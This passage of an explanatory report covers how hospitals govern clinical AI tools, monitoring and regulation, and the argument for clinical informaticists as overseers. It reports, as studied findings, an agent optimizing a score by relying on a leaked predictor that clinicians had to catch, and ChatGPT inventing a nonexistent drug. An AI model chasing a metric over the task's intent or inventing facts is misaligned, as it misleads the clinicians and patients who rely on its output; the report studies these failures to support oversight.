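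The two studies used different tools and counted different growths. Another possible explanation is that the Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it. They may have kept the skill but relaxed out of habit on the days without it. In Norway, the doctors lost the tool permanently in the last phase, so they had to readjust. If this is right, hospitals should worry most about tools that are available only some of the time. Neither study tested whether doctors who review AI drafts get worse at noticing errors in them, which is the skill that case review depends on.

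### What a hospital committee does

Duke Health in North Carolina was among the first to set up formal system oversight. Its framework requires models to pass checkpoints at each stage and already covered 52 models when its designers published it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026). *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes Duke's current practice and recommends procedures for other hospitals. Economou works in Duke's program.

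The work starts at intake, when a team proposes a tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend that this team include a clinician who knows the affected work and someone who understands the technology, even if a vendor built the tool. The team states what the tool is for. This is harder for a language model that can answer almost anything, so the team has to set limits. For the tool that drafts replies, it might allow questions about refills and test results but exclude chest pain. The team also lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each problem is, and how the team plans to prevent it.

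A separate governance team then reviews the proposal, including the results of local validation. It should ask for results on the patients for whom staff will use the tool, because the overall result may not hold for them. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations had better estimated results than the treatments doctors had chosen. But that advantage disappeared for patients who had many plausible treatment options that varied widely, and these are the patients for whom a doctor is most likely to want advice.

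Before launch, the team names the people responsible for the tool, trains its users and sets the levels of error that will trigger action. It also plans how staff will work if the hospital has to turn the tool off. At Duke, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner.

Once a Duke tool is in use, staff can mark a patient safety report as involving AI. A clinician from the AI program and a central monitor then join the tool's owners in the usual investigation. A separate database collects complaints that don't involve safety, such as that a tool is awkward to use. Dashboards show leaders how many problems each tool has had and how serious they were. Adding a mark to an existing form is sensible because it adds little work for busy staff, but someone still has to suspect that AI was involved. Patients often don't know a hospital is using an AI tool, so they are unlikely to report problems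 with it.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) points out a more basic problem with relying on reports. A model often gets worse gradually, without any single event that a person would report. In the draft-reply example, the rise from 2 to 6 percent might not lead to any safety reports if doctors corrected every bad draft. A hospital therefore also has to check a sample of outputs on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained.

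The last stage is change or retirement. A vendor's update can require a new review, and someone has to take over when a tool's owner leaves the job. The flu reminder, which stayed off while the person responsible was on leave, shows what can happen if no one does. Joyce and colleagues do not report how many problems Duke's program has caught or whether it has made patients safer.

Other hospitals focus more on the stages before launch. At Bryan Health, which Joyce and colleagues also describe, five groups review a proposed tool, each with its own 12 questions, so a tool that goes through all five is reviewed against 60 questions before it reaches a patient. Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after launch.

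### How many hospitals check their tools

Most American hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check them for accuracy and half check them for bias, according to Hussein and colleagues. A hospital that tested a model once before launch could count as checking it, so the share that keeps testing is probably lower.

Vendors add AI features to software that hospitals already use, sometimes in a routine update, so a hospital may have AI tools that it doesn't know about and therefore can't check. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory that lists every clinical AI tool, its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. They report that many health systems already keep one, but that accountability for each tool is often unclear in practice.

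Small hospitals have the most trouble overseeing AI. Hussein and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for governing medical AI and concluded that most suit large academic centers with specialists in data science, statistics and quality improvement. The frameworks also contain less guidance on judging products built elsewhere, which is most of what a small hospital needs. Hussein and colleagues propose a five-level scale so that a hospital can choose a target that fits its resources. The scale rates a hospital's procedures and doesn't measure whether patients are better off.

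Small hospitals also have too few cases to notice a change quickly. If a hospital sends 50 drafted replies a week and the error rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, it goes from one error a week to three, which could easily be chance. Ten such hospitals that pooled their data would see a rise from 10 errors a week to 30. The American College of Radiology runs a registry like this, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools and reports back to each hospital.

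### Who can switch a tool off

Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on what it finds. A committee may be reluctant to remove an alert, as at Brigham and Women's Hospital. This is merely annoying if the alert is a useless reminder, but it could be dangerous if a model has begun to give bad advice. A sensible rule is to let one named person pause a tool immediately and to require the committee's approval to turn it back on. Staff who use the tool should know who that person is, since nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts.

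The person who introduced a tool is a poor choice to judge it, because admitting a failure would be embarrassing. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the governance and deployment teams share no members, if possible. This is a problem for clinical informaticists, who often help choose a tool, set it up and then monitor it. In a small hospital with one informaticist, the informaticist could supply the data and the quality or patient safety office could make the final decision.

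Oversight also takes paid staff time. If each of the 52 models in Duke's early program needed only two hours of checking a month, the total would be 104 hours, well over half of a full-time job. Each new tool adds to this work until the hospital retires it. A hospital that funds the launch of its tools but not the later checks will tend to have more tools than it can monitor.

Many hospitals depend on one vendor for an AI model, the records it uses and the reports on how well it works. If the vendor's definition of sepsis is too narrow, for example, the model and the report on it can share that mistake. A hospital can guard against this by having its own clinicians review a random sample of charts. It may still lack leverage over the vendor if it can't do without the vendor's alerts, like the health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to choose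 vendors who will disclose known risks and to require them to announce any change that could affect safety.

Money can also influence what a hospital counts as success. Bryan Health's planned monitoring will include a tool's return on investment. That is reasonable for a hospital with a limited budget, but it can conflict with safety. Suppose a tool that writes up visits starts to record more diagnoses than patients have. The hospital may collect more from insurers, the notes will look more thorough, and the tool will look successful in a financial report. Clinicians reading one note at a time might let an extra diagnosis pass. To catch the pattern, someone would have to compare the rate of each diagnosis before and after the hospital adopted the tool, and that person should not report to the department that gains from the billing. Legal requirements can similarly distort these decisions,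 as with the alerts that hospitals keep for compliance.

### What the rules require

No single American rule assigns the work of reviewing AI outputs and overseeing AI systems in hospitals. Joyce and colleagues describe federal oversight as split among several agencies, with states adding their own laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which includes some clinical decision support but excludes many administrative and documentation tools.

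Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, CDS can avoid being classed as a device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The law therefore accepts the possibility of case review as a safeguard. In the dermatology experiment, however, physicians had the model's sources in front of them and still abandoned correct answers, which is a reason for caution about this safeguard.

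In guidance on CDS revised in January 2026, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Showing more options isn't necessarily safer, even if this change looks like a loosening of oversight. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw one recommended treatment made better decisions than those who saw only a list of treatments to avoid.

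For software that counts as a device, the FDA lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes. Yang and colleagues consider this an important advance but argue that it suits planned changes better than unexpected shifts in how a language model behaves.

Another federal rule, issued in December 2023, required developers of certified EHRs to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply, such as what data the models were trained on and how they performed in tests of accuracy and fairness. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. Without them, a hospital would have to get the information through its contract, which is easier for a large health system than for a rural hospital.

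The closest thing to a national standard for hospitals is the joint guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued in September 2025. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up governance teams from several disciplines, tell patients about AI and monitor tools continuously. They also count near misses and declines in a tool's performance as safety events, so a hospital that follows the guidance would record problems that ordinary incident reports leave out. They presented the guidance as voluntary and said a voluntary certification would follow.

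The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the people who oversee AI systems. Developers must design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output in individual cases and stop them. Organizations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have not taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

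## The case for hybrid roles, premise by premise

The European rules leave open which profession should supply the people who oversee AI. In hospitals, clinical informaticists think it should be theirs.

*AI in Health Care*, which makes the argument most directly, describes board-certified informaticists as "among the few medical professionals trained in the fundamentals of AI." They know the codes and databases behind the data that models use. Clinical work has taught them how a badly designed tool disrupts care, and leading EHR projects has taught them how to get staff to work differently. The letter recommends that hospitals create paid, system-wide posts for them, typically starting at one or two days a week. It also cites a call for informaticists to formally review a model's safety information before the model is used in patient care.

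In 2024, NEJM AI published a related proposal for an executive called the chief health AI officer. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, had helped test Epic's sepsis model at Michigan and now holds that title at UC San Diego Health. In Healthcare IT News' *A Chief AI Officer needs help from execs with exceptional domain expertise*, Singh argues that hospitals should create the post to make someone accountable for all their AI, not out of fear of missing out.

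Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, propose a "clinical AI physician." They compare AI to medical imaging and tissue microscopy, which began as technical aids and grew into the specialties of radiology and pathology. In their view, current informatics training covers related but different skills. A clinical AI physician would also need to judge how a model performs in different patient groups, watch for declining performance, manage updates, and explain a model's risks to patients and staff. They leave open whether this should be a new specialty or a track within clinical informatics.

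Most of these advocates have a stake in the answer. The letter comes from the profession it recommends, Singh holds the post he helped propose, and Bates reports grants, fees or equity from several health technology companies. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at their evidence. To show that informaticists are qualified, the letter cites training requirements, examination outlines, an analysis of what informaticists do at work and a survey of fellows. These sources describe what informaticists learn and do, but don't compare hospitals that employ them with hospitals that don't.

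The argument depends on four premises, and anyone who wants to apply it outside hospitals needs a fifth:

1. Clinicians have knowledge that the system needs.
2. Engineers can't get that knowledge without help.
3. One person trained in both fields does better than a team of specialists.
4. Better specification and oversight improve patients' outcomes.
5. What works in hospitals also works for AI in other fields.

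### Clinicians have knowledge that the system needs

A recent experiment measured the value of one piece of clinical knowledge. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which clinicians ask for a model in ordinary language and a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code, builds it. One task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A model can therefore score well by learning to spot drains, but it would be of little use because a patient with a drain usually has a diagnosis already.

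A clinician recognized this danger and asked the agent to make the model depend less on drains. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed using a small public dataset to build a second model that could find drains. The clinician agreed. The agent then used the second model's output to balance the training images and to discourage the main model from learning about drains.

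| | Without the clinician's request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between drains and the model's predictions | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that came from images with drains | 40% | 19% |
| AUROC for images without drains, first test dataset | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AUROC for images without drains, second test dataset | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| AUROC for images without drains, Nagoya hospital | 0.70 | 0.90 |

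If drains had no effect on false alarms, about 16 percent of them would have come from images with drains. The request therefore removed most of the excess above that share. It also made the model more accurate for patients without drains, the ones a screening tool could help.

This is good evidence that the model needed something the clinician knew. But the clinician also had to know that models take shortcuts, which is technical knowledge. Other researchers had already labeled drains in part of the same image collection, so people in the field knew about the problem. A doctor who had never worked with AI might not have thought of it. The experiment supports combining clinical and technical knowledge at least as much as it supports asking clinicians what they want.

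### Engineers can't get that knowledge without help

The engineers who built PUFF got what they needed from one lung physiologist in less than 50 hours, so this premise is not true of every subject. It is more plausible for a whole hospital, where an engineer would have to question people in dozens of specialties. Language models now weaken it further, because they can generate some of the questions and answers.

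An early test, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, used seven alerts that informaticists had reviewed in Vanderbilt's Clickbusters contest, including the live-vaccine alert. Researchers gave ChatGPT a summary of each alert's logic and asked what to add or exclude. They mixed its 36 suggestions with 29 that four physicians and a pharmacist had made during the contest. Five CDS experts then rated them all from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from ChatGPT.

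| Average rating | ChatGPT | Informaticists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Useful | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Overall | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Still, 9 of the 20 highest-scoring suggestions were ChatGPT's. It was good at recalling general medical knowledge. For the live-vaccine alert, it listed immunosuppressive drugs and treatments that the rule might be missing, such as rituximab and radiation therapy, but it also listed "etanerfigut," which doesn't exist.

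Another of its suggestions was to exclude patients on chemotherapy from the live-vaccine alert. Taken literally, this would switch off the warning for some of the people who need it most. The experts gave it 4.5 for usefulness but 2.6 for acceptance, probably because they saw that the underlying idea was right even though the instruction was wrong. An engineer without medical training might have built it as written.

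The informaticists' best suggestions depended more on local knowledge. The top-rated suggestion was to send an alert about nausea after surgery to fellows, who are doctors in advanced training, as well. Another was to have the same alert check the patient's last anesthesia evaluation for a history of nausea, because it was checking only the problem list. ChatGPT had only the summary of the rule, so it lacked information about where Vanderbilt's anesthesiologists record that history.

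The ratings measure what experts thought of the suggestions, not the results of using them. ChatGPT's suggestions were also more than twice as long on average, so the raters may often have guessed which ones were ChatGPT's. The raters had formal training in informatics, like the people who wrote the human suggestions, and may have preferred the way their colleagues think. Researchers who knew the alerts wrote the prompts, so the study tested ChatGPT as an informaticist's assistant, not as a replacement.

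The ChatGPT of early 2023 is also long out of date. The coding agent that Zhao and colleagues tested used Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, and did much more of the intermediary's work. It turned each request into a structured specification for the clinician to check. It then wrote the code and tried up to 30 changes, keeping only those that raised the score of the model it was working on, as measured on validation data. The researchers kept a test set that the agent never saw. In one of the 12 tasks, the agent raised the share of melanomas that a model caught from 60 to 91 percent, at a specificity of 80 percent.

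The agent also questioned requests, as MYCIN's knowledge engineers did. When a clinician wanted software to outline each chamber of the heart on a chest X-ray, the agent explained that the boundaries between chambers are hard to see and recommended judging the model mainly on the outline of the whole heart. Another clinician asked for an outline of the pelvic bones, but the available labels covered only the heads of the thigh bones. The agent noticed the mismatch and helped narrow the task.

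The agent could also take alert burden into account. One clinician wanted a second reader that would point out possible collapsed lungs without interrupting routine work. The agent built a model with a standard alert threshold and a higher one. The higher threshold reduced false alerts from 2.6 to 0.7 percent of normal lung tips at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. It might also miss cases that the standard threshold would catch, so the clinician still had to decide whether fewer false alerts justified that risk.

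Someone also has to check the agent's reasoning. The agent's user guide for the collapsed-lung model gives a default threshold that catches only about 60 percent of cases. The guide also describes a missed case as more harmful than a false alarm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The default may still be right for some uses, but a clinician who had never learned how thresholds work might not notice the tension.

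All six clinicians who tried the system agreed that the agent understood their goals, but three wanted extensive outside testing before anyone used its models on patients. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the agent with an ordinary development team. They point out that a control group is hard to find because about 90 percent of programmers already use coding agents every week.

Engineers still need help, but it no longer has to come entirely from a person trained in both fields. An AI agent can supply general medical facts and ask sensible questions. It has more trouble with facts about a particular hospital that are not written down or that it can't access.

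### One person trained in both does better than a team

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of people catching an agent's mistakes. In the system, an agent reads clinical notes and looks for a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, that predict an outcome. After each round, a team spends one or two hours reviewing the result and changes the agent's instructions or data.

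One team worked on predicting which children with a head injury had a brain injury, using records from two hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members were a pediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists.

| Round | What the team had changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.92 |
| 2 | Removed children who already had scan results; banned questions about how notes were written | 0.90 |
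| 3 | Required each factor to raise or lower the risk as medicine would predict | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two hospitals equal weight | 0.91 |

In the first round, the agent chose "brain bleed" as a predictor. Doctors normally learn of a bleed only from a scan, and the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order one. The team investigated and found that many children had come from other emergency departments with a diagnosis already in their notes. Removing these children from the data lowered the AUROC, so optimizing for AUROC gave the agent no reason to remove them.

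After the third round, the team found that the AUROC was 0.93 at the Oakland hospital but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three times as many patients, and as a trauma center it receives sicker children. Giving the hospitals equal weight raised Mission Bay's AUROC to 0.80 without lowering Oakland's.

A second team, with an anesthesiologist, an analyst and two data scientists, worked on predicting kidney injury after surgery. They noticed that the agent was using only the patient's characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. After they changed the instructions and added the anesthesiologist's suggestions, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Part of this gain came from correcting the researchers' own default instructions, so the full gain overstates how much the agent missed by itself.

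These teams did the work that advocates attribute to a hybrid role, and did it by talking to one another. Feng and colleagues did not compare them with a single informaticist, who might have found the same problems in less time. The team members had also chosen to work on medical AI, and some probably knew a lot about each other's fields.

The main advantage of a hybrid person is that they can spot alone a problem that a team would catch only through discussion. For example, a doctor may see nothing odd about using "brain bleed" as a predictor of brain injury, and a data scientist may not know that it takes a scan to see one. In a team, one of them has to mention the predictor and the other has to realize what is wrong with it.

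But a clinical informaticist usually knows only part of medicine well. A pathologist who becomes an informaticist still has to ask an oncologist how long chemotherapy suppresses the immune system, much as an engineer would. The five experts who rated ChatGPT's suggestions came from five different fields. So hiring an informaticist makes elicitation easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

The "trained in both" part is also uncertain. Deliberato and colleagues, who want more countries to certify informaticists, acknowledge that most training programs predate the widespread use of AI and "fall short in preparing professionals for today's needs." Writing for AIMed, Anthony Chang, a physician executive at a children's hospital in California, accepts several backgrounds for a chief AI officer, including data scientists who have focused on health care and clinicians who have learned about AI.

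#### Critics of the single expert

Some hospital leaders object to putting one person in charge of AI. Robeznieks (2024), in *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?*, reports that every member of a panel at a health technology conference answered no to that question. One panelist, Brett Oliver, chief medical information officer of Baptist Health Medical Group in Kentucky, worries that everyone else will think "Oh great, that's Brett, he's taking care of it" and stop paying attention.

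In Oliver's example, a vendor offers a free AI upgrade for a radiotherapy machine. The offer goes to the people who run the machine, so they have to know enough to ask whether the hospital has evaluated it. Baptist Health set up a committee with members from its clinical, legal, financial and other divisions, and a center where staff bring proposals for using AI.

Leaders quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *The case against AI chiefs for health systems* make a similar point. Robert Bart, a chief medical information officer at UPMC in Pittsburgh, expects existing executives to learn how AI affects their own work and thinks a new post would add to an already crowded leadership. According to Cary and colleagues, the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct also favors a team, with clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives sharing oversight.

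Bart and Oliver hold informatics posts themselves, so this is partly an argument within the profession about titles. They oppose a separate AI chief but don't object to employing informaticists. Oliver's objection, though, applies to any expert a hospital relies on too heavily. The flu reminder that stayed off while the person responsible was on leave is a small example. Singh's point about accountability also has support, since Mayo's worst alerts had no clear clinical owner. A hospital can respond to both concerns by naming an owner and a deputy for each system and teaching other staff when to call them.

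Bonnie Boles, chief medical information officer at Tanner Health in Georgia, told Becker's Hospital Review that employing teams of AI scientists isn't feasible for a community hospital. Boles wants a chief AI officer who understands health care well. A large academic center can hire a team of specialists instead of a hybrid person, but a small hospital may have to choose between a hybrid person and nobody. The case for the role is probably strongest at small hospitals, although some can't afford even one such person.

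#### What the trials can show

Reviews of CDS trials offer some indirect evidence. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. It measured how much each system increased the share of patients who received the care it recommended, and whether systems with certain features produced larger increases.

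| Feature of the system | Trials with it | Extra improvement, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Developed in consultation with users | 7 | 0.1 (−7.3 to 7.5) |
| Design considered how users work | 35 | 1.2 (−2.7 to 5.2) |
| Design considered alert fatigue | 17 | 1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |
| Developed by the researchers who ran the trial | 62 | −1.5 (−5.1 to 2.0) |
| Lets the user carry out the advice directly | 58 | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
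| Requires a response and a reason | 20 | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |

Consulting users made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against the argument. Only seven trials reported doing it, and the estimate is so uncertain that consultation could more than double the effect of a typical system or eliminate it. Other researchers may have consulted users without reporting it. The two features with clearer benefits are design choices that an informaticist might make, though a vendor could also build them in. The review tested 18 such features, so about one would appear to matter by chance alone.

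An earlier review by the same group came closer to comparing hospitals and found larger improvements at institutions with long experience in clinical informatics, which would support the advocates. When Kwan and colleagues repeated the analysis with many more trials, they found no association between the size of the improvement and particular institutions or mature systems built in-house.

In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials and found that the odds of success were 4.35 times as high when developers tested their own systems. If 40 percent of independently tested systems succeeded, about 74 percent of developer-tested systems would succeed at those odds.

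Roshanov and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation. One is that developers understand their system and know how to fit it into clinical decisions, which is much like the case for informaticists. The other is that developers may publish fewer of their failures, exaggerate their successes, or design trials that are more likely to show a benefit. The later review by Kwan and colleagues gives some support to the second, because it found that systems built by the researchers did not produce larger improvements. The two results don't strictly conflict, though, because Roshanov and colleagues counted whether each trial succeeded, while Kwan and colleagues measured the size of the improvement.

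None of this evidence isolates the effect of the hybrid role, because the trials compared a system with usual care, not hospitals with and without an informaticist. Roshanov and colleagues could not assess leadership, institutional support or user training, which are some of the main things an informaticist is supposed to provide.

A more direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could plant ten faults in a copy of an EHR, such as an outdated drug code and a label that measures cost instead of need. They could give some copies to informaticists working alone and others to pairs of clinicians and engineers, allow both groups the same total hours, and compare how many faults they found. A health system that plans to put informaticists into every specialty, as WakeMed does, could also randomize the order in which specialties get one and compare those that already have one with those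 still waiting.

### Better specification and oversight improve patients' outcomes

Across the trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, CDS increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39 percent received that care, so the typical system raised the share to about 45 percent, and more than half of patients still did not receive it.

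The effect on patients' health was much smaller. Thirty trials reported yes-or-no outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, bleeding, readmission or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. For every 1,000 patients, about 58 more received the recommended care, while about 3 more had the better outcome. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of trials.

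The earlier reviews behind Roshanov and colleagues' analysis show the same pattern. Clinical decision support (CDS) improved care in 52 to 64 percent of studies, depending on the topic, but improved patients' health in only 15 to 31 percent of the studies that measured it.

One reason for the gap is that much recommended care is only weakly connected to outcomes. A reminder may lead a doctor to order a test whose result changes nothing. Better specification can't fix this unless somebody also asks whether the recommendation is worth an alert.

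Another reason is that clinicians don't use much of the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found an average uptake of 34 percent. If unused advice has no effect, and the same uptake applied to the trials above, an average gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of about 17 points where clinicians used the advice. This suggests informaticists could achieve a lot by making advice easier to use. But only 12 percent of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so the true uptake could be quite different.

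A third explanation is that EHR vendors are to blame. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar and Samal (2020) attributed the weak results to the difficulty of developing good tools inside commercial EHRs, according to the summary in NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. If they are right, even an excellent informaticist has limited room to improve the results. But the trials offer little support for this explanation. Systems in Epic's commercial EHR produced gains 3.8 points larger than the others, although chance could explain the difference.

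The gains also varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported gains in recommended care of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. The only clear predictors of a larger gain were pediatric patients and a low starting rate of recommended care, and these explained little of the variation. Many of the pediatric trials took place at large university centers with mature information systems, and those centers may have employed skilled informaticists. That would fit the advocates' argument, but many other differences between those centers and ordinary hospitals could also explain the larger gains.

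The average effect of CDS is also the wrong measure of what oversight is worth. The reviews compare having a system with not having one, but the premise is about the difference between good and bad systems, and much of the value of oversight comes from finding the bad ones. In Yale's trial of kidney alerts, 379 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals had alerts. An improvement of 0.3 percentage points would help about one of them, but 27 more of them died than expected from the control group's death rate. Chance may explain some or all of those extra deaths. If it doesn't, switching off that one alert would help patients more than adding many useful reminders.

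Only a randomized trial revealed the possible harm at Yale, and careful specification would not have prevented it. The premise is therefore more convincing for oversight that measures patient outcomes than for better specification alone. An informaticist can help arrange such measurements, but the hospital has to be willing to pay for them and act on the results.

### What works in hospitals also works for AI in other fields

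Contract law has a similar role. Some large law firms employ lawyers who maintain templates and set up drafting software for their colleagues instead of advising clients. Like informaticists, they have to find out what practitioners mean and turn it into instructions that software can follow. A partner who asks for "our usual confidentiality clause" leaves exceptions unstated, as does a doctor who asks for a warning about live vaccines.

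Feedback is much slower in contract law. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient who triggered a sepsis alert had sepsis, and Michigan could count 843 correct alerts in less than a year. A badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later, and most contracts never come before a court. A firm can therefore calculate a PPV for software that flags risky clauses only by asking other lawyers whether they agree with the flags. This makes local validation, one of the most useful things informaticists did for sepsis models, a test of agreement between experts.

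The two professions also owe their duties to different people. A doctor has a duty to the patient, who is also the person most likely to suffer if the software is wrong. A lawyer has a duty to the client, but the software can also harm the other party to a contract. If it learns to draft clauses that mislead that party, the firm may count this as a success, and a lawyer who notices may have no duty to object. A lawyer's oversight therefore does less to protect the people at risk than a doctor's does.

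Hospitals and law firms are more alike in their liability. Courts judge a doctor accused of malpractice against what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* points out that AI complicates this standard, because a surgeon might be negligent for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Developers may also be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users, and hospitals for careless implementation or oversight. These risks give a hospital a financial reason to pay someone to monitor its systems. Law firms have much the same reason, since clients can sue them for malpractice. The incentive is weaker for a company whose software harms many people slightly, because none of them has enough at stake to sue.

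Both fields also limit what software can do without a person. In most of the hospital cases above, nothing happened to a patient until a clinician acted on the alert or advice, and a contract normally binds nobody until the parties agree to it. Each field therefore has a natural point for case review, though the weaknesses of case review remain. An agent that changes computer code or sends messages can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. Whoever oversees it has to rely much more on limits set in advance, which hospitals have only begun to try.

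Specification skills probably transfer best to other fields. Asking about exceptions, testing a rule on old cases and recording the reason for each choice should be as useful in a law firm as in a hospital. Catching harm depends more on conditions that are unusually favorable in medicine, where outcomes often appear quickly, hospitals record many of them, and professionals have a duty to the person at risk.
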